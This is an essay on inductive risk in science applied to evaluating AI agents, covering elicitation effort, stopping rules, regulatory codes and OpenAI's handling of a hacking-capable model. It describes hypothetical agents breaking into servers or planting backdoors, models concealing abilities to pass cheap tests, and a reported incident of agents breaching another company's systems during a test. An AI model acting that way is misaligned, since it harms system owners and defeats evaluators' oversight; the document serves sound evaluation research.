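Philosophers of science have long disagreed about whether the people who gather the evidence should weigh the consequences of these mistakes. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that they can't avoid it. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how serious a mistake would be. We demand much more confidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

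Rudner thought that scientists often make this decision without noticing. Many use a 5% significance level out of habit, although doing so means choosing how often to risk a false positive. He wondered how sure the Manhattan Project scientists had been, before the first atomic explosion, that the chain reaction wouldn't spread out of control, and whether they had ever asked themselves that question. By the same reasoning, a tester who writes "the model showed restraint" has judged how bad each possible mistake would be, perhaps without knowing it.

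Jeffrey concluded instead that scientists should stop accepting and rejecting hypotheses and only report probabilities. Suppose a test makes it fairly probable that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus. That could be good enough for a vet inoculating a pet monkey, but not for a doctor inoculating a child. A scientist who accepts or rejects the batch will serve one of them badly. Always applying the strictest standard doesn't solve the problem, because the vet would then throw away vaccine that was fine for the monkey.

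Rudner had anticipated this reply. He wrote that a scientist who reports a probability of 90% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 90%, and so has still decided that the evidence for it is strong enough. Jeffrey answered that scientists shouldn't accept that hypothesis either, but he considered this one of the most serious objections to his view. He also admitted that his view requires a satisfactory theory of probability and doesn't resemble ordinary science, since physics books list Maxwell's equations without giving their probability. He thought these difficulties might make his own view untenable, but that they wouldn't make Rudner's tenable.

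Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, agreed with Rudner and added two arguments. People treat what scientists say as authoritative, so scientists share responsibility for harm they could have foreseen. Scientists also take risks long before they have a probability to report, when they choose a method, classify the data and interpret the results.

Her main example is a 1978 study of dioxin, a toxic pollutant, by researchers at Dow Chemical. They found tumours in 20 of the 50 female rats on the middle dose. Other pathologists later re-examined the same liver slides. The count was 27 in a 1980 review for the US Environmental Protection Agency and 9 in a 1990 review requested by the paper industry, in which seven experts settled their disagreements by majority vote. A pathologist who classes every borderline growth as harmless makes dioxin look safer and puts the public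 at risk, while one who classes them all as cancer may cause needless regulation. An official who sees only the totals can't correct for either habit.

Testers of AI agents face similar choices. Suppose an agent has 200 opportunities to break into a neighbouring server and never does, but in six runs it scans the server for weaknesses before moving on. The tester will report an attempt rate of 3% if the scans count as attempts, or no attempts and, by the rule of three, a rate that is probably below 1.5% if they don't. The tester should give both figures.

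Which choice is cautious can depend on the decision being made. Suppose the agent gets halfway into a replica server when asked, and a lenient tester marks this as a success. The lenient mark is cautious for someone deciding whether to protect the real server, because it errs towards treating the agent as dangerous, but it is reckless for someone deciding whether to praise the agent's restraint, because it makes the agent's clean record look more impressive than it is.

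Jeffrey's advice works well for the conclusion of a tester's report. A hospital and the maker of a shopping app might read the same report about the same agent, and they need probabilities so they can apply their own thresholds. Douglas is right about everything before the conclusion, where the tester has already made choices on the readers' behalf. Testers can make most of these choices visible by listing the runs they discarded, the borderline cases and the point at which they stopped trying to elicit the ability, and by saying which way each choice pushed the result.

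Some readers will still need a verdict, since a company's safety policy may allow only "pass" or "fail". The tester can then state how much worse the verdict assumes one mistake to be than the other. For example, the report could say that the evidence is strong enough to act as if the system held back, provided that wrongly concluding this would be at most nine times as bad as wrongly rejecting it. The maker of the shopping app could use that verdict, and the hospital would know that it shouldn't.

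Douglas sees little point in scientists weighing these consequences when the chance of error is negligible or a mistake would affect nothing outside the research. She also insists that wanting a claim to be true is never a reason to believe it. A developer can demand stronger evidence because a mistake would be terrible, but it can't treat its hopes for a product launch as evidence that the model is restrained.

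### How OpenAI acted before it was sure about Astra

In August 2026 OpenAI had to decide how to handle Astra, an unreleased model, before it had established whether Astra could hack at the level its safety policy calls "Critical". Under that policy, the Preparedness Framework, a model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a broad goal. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached this level. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent.

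Twenty-five days later, on 1 September, OpenAI judged that Astra had reached the level. As evidence, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra had found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected web browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. Astra had also gone from an ordinary account to full control of a well-protected operating system.

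The same kind of threshold applies to a decision like this, but to the probability that the system has the ability rather than the probability that it held back. If missing a Critical ability would be 50 times worse than taking unnecessary precautions, a company should take the precautions whenever the probability of the ability exceeds 1/51, or about 2%. OpenAI published neither a probability nor its estimate of how bad each mistake would be, so outsiders can't tell what threshold it used. But a company that takes precautions because it can't rule out an ability is probably using a low threshold.

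The precautions took time and computing power. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release. The company also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. It estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing as the activity being monitored. OpenAI was responding both to Astra and to an incident in July, when other OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company, during a hacking test.

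OpenAI's caution also burdened other people. *OpenAI pauses work on new Astra model to boost safeguards* (Fiegerman, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said keeping powerful models "to a chosen few" was not a good strategy, but that the company needed a little longer to release Astra safely. OpenAI also expected its safeguards to interrupt some legitimate work, including work by people defending their own networks. If such delays leave security flaws unrepaired for longer, too much caution about hacking can make hacking easier.

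OpenAI's Critical classification describes what Astra can do, so good behavior would not lower it. The company tested separately whether Astra respects restrictions. Astra's ability was relatively easy to establish because it succeeded in the tests. If the testers had found no working attacks, OpenAI would have had to decide how many failures were enough to lift the precautions.

Restraint becomes more important once people outside the laboratory use a model. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company can't yet fully rely on a model's alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its developers intend) to prevent harm. During research it therefore relies heavily on isolation, and it trains its most advanced models without live internet access. As a model gains wider access, preventing harm depends more on alignment and other controls. Being wrong about restraint also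 becomes more dangerous, because the model can reach real systems. Evidence that justified trusting a model inside an isolated test network may therefore be too weak to justify trusting it on a customer's computer.

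## How much elicitation effort the stakes require

There is always another method to try, as the sceptic says, but most of those methods don't matter to someone with a particular decision to make. The company with the payroll server wants to know whether its agent could break in during the coming year, on the company's own machines, with the tools it will have there. A method that works only after a month of retraining is irrelevant unless somebody is going to retrain the agent. Testers therefore need to try only the methods that could affect the decision, and they can stop when another test would not be worth the effort.

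### Whose effort testers have to match

Testers first have to ask who or what might bring the ability out. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* distinguishes two kinds of elicitation that use much the same techniques. Human-bounding elicitation estimates the most a person could get out of a model by prompting it, giving it tools or retraining it. Generalization-bounding elicitation estimates the most the model might do on its own in deployment, where something it encounters could trigger behaviour that never appeared in testing.

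In both jobs, testers replace someone or something they don't trust with a stand-in that is at least as dangerous. A red team stands in for human users, and testers judge whether it is good enough mostly by comparing its labour and skill with those of the users. Redwood Research gives the example of 100 full-time contractors, who would outnumber the likely pool of lone terrorists and probably have more skill. If the contractors can't get the model to help with an attack, a lone terrorist probably can't either.

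The stand-in for the model is a version of it that behaves as badly as the original might. Suppose a developer worries that its coding agent could hide backdoors (secret ways into a program) in the company's software. A red team can prompt the model to plant as many backdoors as it can in similar programming tasks, under the usual monitoring. The developer can then estimate how many the agent could plant in a month of real work.

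A claim of restraint usually calls for generalization-bounding elicitation, because it concerns what the agent could have done by itself. Testers then have only a finite amount of effort to match. Suppose the payroll agent does 400 tasks a month with up to 5 million tokens for each. If it starts every task afresh, testers need to find out what it can do with 5 million tokens. If it can leave notes for itself, it could spread one break-in over many tasks, and the relevant budget could be the whole year's 24 billion tokens. Testing with that many tokens would still be affordable, costing upwards of $5,000 at the $10 average that AISI reports for a run of up to 50 million tokens.

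Testers can match budgets more easily than they can match the situations the agent will face. The agent will do 4,800 tasks in that year, and one of them might prompt a break-in that no test did. Testers can partly get around this by directly asking the agent to break in. They can then see whether it is able to, without having to find the situation that would trigger it.

When testing for restraint, testers should also avoid giving the agent more resources than it really had. If the agent breaks into a replica server using 500 million tokens and professional hacking software, the company has good reason to repair the real server, but not to praise the agent for staying out of it. Testers need one trial with generous resources to judge the danger, and another with the agent's actual resources to judge whether it held back.

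### When another test is worth its cost

Another test is worth paying for only if one of its possible results would change the decision. Suppose the testers have failed to get the payroll agent into the replica, and think there is still a 4% chance that it has the ability. Extra protection for the server would cost $100,000. If the agent has the ability and the server has no extra protection, the company expects to lose $2 million, after allowing for the chance that the agent never uses the ability. Going without the extra protection therefore costs $80,000 on average, which is less than the price of the protection, so the company would not buy it.

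The testers now propose a new kind of test that costs $15,000 and has a 50% chance of revealing the ability if the system has it. The overall chance that the test reveals the ability is 2%. If it did, the company would spend $100,000 to avoid an expected loss of $2 million, for a net saving of $1.9 million.

value of a test = chance of discovery × loss avoided − cost of the test

The test is worth 0.02 × $1,900,000 − $15,000, or $23,000. If it finds nothing, the ability becomes less likely, so the next test is worth less. Here is how the value falls if each new test would catch half of what the earlier ones missed:

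| Test | Probability of ability beforehand | Chance of discovery | Average saving | Value after cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4.0% | 2.0% | $38,000 | $23,000 |
| Second | 2.0% | 1.0% | $19,400 | $4,400 |
| Third | 1.0% | 0.5% | $9,800 | −$5,200 |

The company should run two tests and then stop, although a 1% chance that the system has the ability would remain. Expecting a test to catch half is optimistic if it resembles the old ones. A test that caught only a tenth would save $7,600 on average even if the testers ran it first, so it wouldn't be worth its $15,000 cost.

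Higher stakes don't always call for more testing, which pays best when the decision is close or the precautions are expensive. If a break-in would cost $20 million instead of $2 million, a 4% chance of the ability means an expected loss of $800,000, and the company should buy the protection at once. A single test would be worthless, because one failure would lower the probability only to about 2%, still far too high to do without protection. Five failures in a row would lower it enough, but at $15,000 per test, no series would repay its cost. At $5,000 per test, a series of five would cost about $24,000 on average and save about $71,000.

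When the decision is whether to rely on restraint, only successful elicitation could change it, because showing that the agent is able makes its clean record stronger evidence of restraint. But sometimes even success wouldn't be enough. Suppose the company starts from even odds that the agent is restrained and needs 99% before it removes the approvals. The agent has had only ten opportunities to break in, and an able, unrestrained agent would have a 10% chance of taking each one. Even if testers proved that the agent is able, its clean record would raise the probability of restraint only to about 74%. The company should wait for more opportunities before paying for elicitation to support that decision.

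### What AISI's tool and protocol optimise

AISI's free software tool, optstop, automates a narrower stopping decision: how many times to repeat a test. Evaluators usually fix the number of repetitions in advance, so they keep repeating tasks after the results are clear. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) explains that optstop instead tracks a credible interval, the range that probably contains the model's true average score. It stops when this range is narrower than a chosen width, such as 5 percentage points, or when more data barely narrows it. If the model succeeds less than 1% of the time, optstop treats the range as five times wider than it is, so it runs more repetitions to check for a rare success.

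Pilditch ran nine evaluations in full, each with about 2,000 runs, and recorded where optstop would have stopped. Stopping there would have saved between 57% and 97% of the runs and changed the scores by an average of 0.6 points out of 100 compared with the full evaluations. The lowest-scoring model succeeded about 5% of the time, so this experiment never triggered the safeguard for rare successes, which Pilditch checked separately. In one set of simulations, ranges that should have contained the true value 94% of the time did so only about 80% of the time.

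The software optimises the precision of a score, which can be quite different from what someone needs to make a decision. Suppose the company will protect its server if the agent's success rate is above 10%. After 15 successes in 30 attempts, the rate is probably between 30% and 70%. That range is wide, but it is well above 10%, so the decision is already clear. Narrowing it to 5 points would take about 1,900 attempts. Pilditch distinguishes rules like optstop's from rules that stop once the evidence is strong enough to choose between hypotheses, and a company with a threshold needs the second kind.

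Repeating an evaluation makes its score more precise, but the score can still be too low. AISI's *Optimal stopping* notes that some evaluations now need hundreds of millions of tokens. Money saved on repetitions will reduce the miss rate only if testers spend it on larger token budgets or different methods.

AISI published its advice on choosing those methods in July 2025, in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*. Its researchers establish a baseline, run a pilot study and keep test answers out of the material they use to improve the agent. They fix glaring failures, check that the agent uses its tools properly, and report methods that didn't help so that colleagues don't try them again. They also use elicitation to estimate what attackers with different skills and resources could achieve. The protocol is meant to make experiments reproducible and underestimates of capability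 less common. It also calls for researchers to try every prompting technique that could help, but they can't try every prompt, so they still have to judge when another isn't worth trying.

Older guidelines from METR (2024) offer a practical stopping point for elicitation. Testers improve the agent on practice tasks, then run the final test. They correct spurious failures, such as those caused by a broken tool, and count the remaining failures as real. But when the claim is that a system held back, a broken tool may be a real obstacle. If the payroll agent worked all year with a faulty command line that made a break-in impossible, it wasn't holding back, even if an engineer could have repaired the fault in an hour.

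### What the rules require

The European Union has a voluntary code of practice for companies that make general-purpose AI models. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that regulators will presume that companies following the code comply with the EU's AI Act. The Act's rules for these models have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission's enforcement powers began a year later, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

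The part of the code on the most advanced models, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires scrutiny in proportion to risk. Companies must use elicitation that is at least state of the art, and must minimise the risk that testers miss an ability or that the model deceives them. At a minimum, they must match what relevant misusers could draw out, and test the model with the tools and software they expect it to have in use. These two minimums resemble Redwood Research's distinction, but testing a model with those tools doesn't by itself show the most it might do with them.

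The code also requires that testers have enough computing power for long runs and reruns, and enough engineers to find the bugs and refusals that lower scores. It treats at least 20 business days as an appropriate testing period for most risks and methods. When companies decide whether a risk is acceptable, they must leave a safety margin for abilities that testers missed and for later improvements.

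None of these duties sets a maximum miss rate. "State of the art" testing only has to match the best available practice, so a company could meet the standard and still miss half of all hidden abilities if nobody knows how to do better.

Company policies vary much more. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the written safety frameworks of twelve companies. Three of their criteria concern how hard and how often a company will test:

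| Criterion | Highest scores | Lowest scores |
|---|---|---|
| Justifies that its elicitation is thorough enough | OpenAI 90%, Anthropic and Microsoft 75% | Five companies at 0% |
| Says how often it will test | Anthropic 100%, Naver 90% | Seven companies at 10% or below |
| Allows for improvements after training, such as better tools | Anthropic and Microsoft 50% | Seven companies at 10% or below |

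OpenAI's 90% score is for its written explanation and doesn't mean that its testers find 90% of hidden abilities. Stelling and colleagues caution that documented commitments may not reflect what companies do. The scores are also based on 2025 texts, and Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026.

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) instead compares what eight companies reported doing with what the code requires. The reported measures include flexible token limits in hacking tests and counting a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeded. These measures show that testers made an effort, but readers would need to know how often such tests miss a capability the model has to judge how much a model's failure means.

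### Where proportionality breaks down

A company can't easily match its testing to the stakes when the stakes depend on the ability it is testing for. A payroll agent puts far more at risk if it can redirect everyone's salary than if it can only reset passwords.

The usual reply is to assume the highest plausible ability and work out the possible losses from that. The company can also begin with cheap tests and add deeper ones if the results are worrying, much as the code allows lighter evaluations between full assessments. But a model that conceals its ability could pass the cheap tests and never prompt the deeper ones. And for the strongest models, the highest plausible ability may be so high that assuming it leads to maximum caution every time, which doesn't help the company decide where to spend its money.

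Assuming high ability would also give a clean record too much weight. Suppose the evidence shows only that the probability that the agent can break in is between 50% and 99%. The company should use 99% when it decides whether to repair the server, and 50% when it decides how much weight to give the agent's clean record.

A second difficulty is that tools improve after a test is over. Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026), in *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, cite an experiment in which the same model passed between 20% and 80% of a set of command-line tasks, depending on the harness. In their own experiment, a small model found all nine planted flaws in a program when it worked inside a pipeline with hand-built tools for detecting flaws. Without those tools, it triggered none of the flaws, though it pointed to the right line of code for two. A tester who saw only the second result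 would have underestimated what someone could build with the model, even though the result was accurate for the model alone.

Testers can give each result an expiry date and test again when something important changes. Redwood Research suggests treating a changing deployment as a series of fixed ones and rerunning the tests as methods improve. Under the code, companies must choose trigger points for new evaluations, such as after a set amount of time, training or user access. They must also reassess their safety framework at least every 12 months, but this requirement doesn't set an expiry date for individual test results.

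A tester can estimate when a test result should expire from how far the agent fell short. Suppose a break-in would take a skilled person 16 hours, and the agent fails at hacking tasks that would take that person more than 4 hours. If better tools double the length of task the agent can complete every six months, it will reach 16 hours in a year. To allow for progress twice as fast, the tester should have the result expire after six months.

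But progress often comes in jumps. No estimate based on steady doubling would have predicted how much GPT-4 Turbo gained from the Naptime software. Retesting after each change works only if testers hear about the change, and a customer who connects the agent to a new hacking tool may not tell them. The developer must also be able to act on what it learns. Redwood Research's proposal therefore assumes that the model stays secure on the developer's own servers.

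A result about what an agent could do in the past doesn't go out of date in the same way. If the agent stayed out of the payroll server in March, a tool released in June can't change whether it could have broken in then. But if the tool gives the agent the ability to break in, even a long record of the agent staying out before June no longer shows that it will hold back.

The reply is weakest when a developer publishes a model's weights. Anyone can then retrain the model for as long as they like, including with methods invented after the release. Redwood Research concedes that a developer probably can't assemble a stand-in for the entire machine-learning research community. An expiry date is little use because the developer can't recall the copies, though defenders might learn about a newly discovered ability from a later test.

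Even then, a red team that uses the community's published methods may keep up with lone attackers, but not with the whole community. A developer can also compare its model with those already available. The EU code, for example, does not require companies to protect a model's weights from theft if the model is less capable than one that anyone can download. By similar reasoning, publishing a model that is worse than existing ones in every relevant way probably adds little danger. If the model is ahead of all of them, the developer has to rely on a forecast of what other people will achieve with it, which no amount of testing before release can replace.

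Testers can still find out whether an unmodified copy of the model holds back in a particular job, given stated tools and budget. The result would help someone who plans to use the model as it is. It does much less to justify publishing the weights, because anyone who downloads them may be able to remove the restraint with further training.
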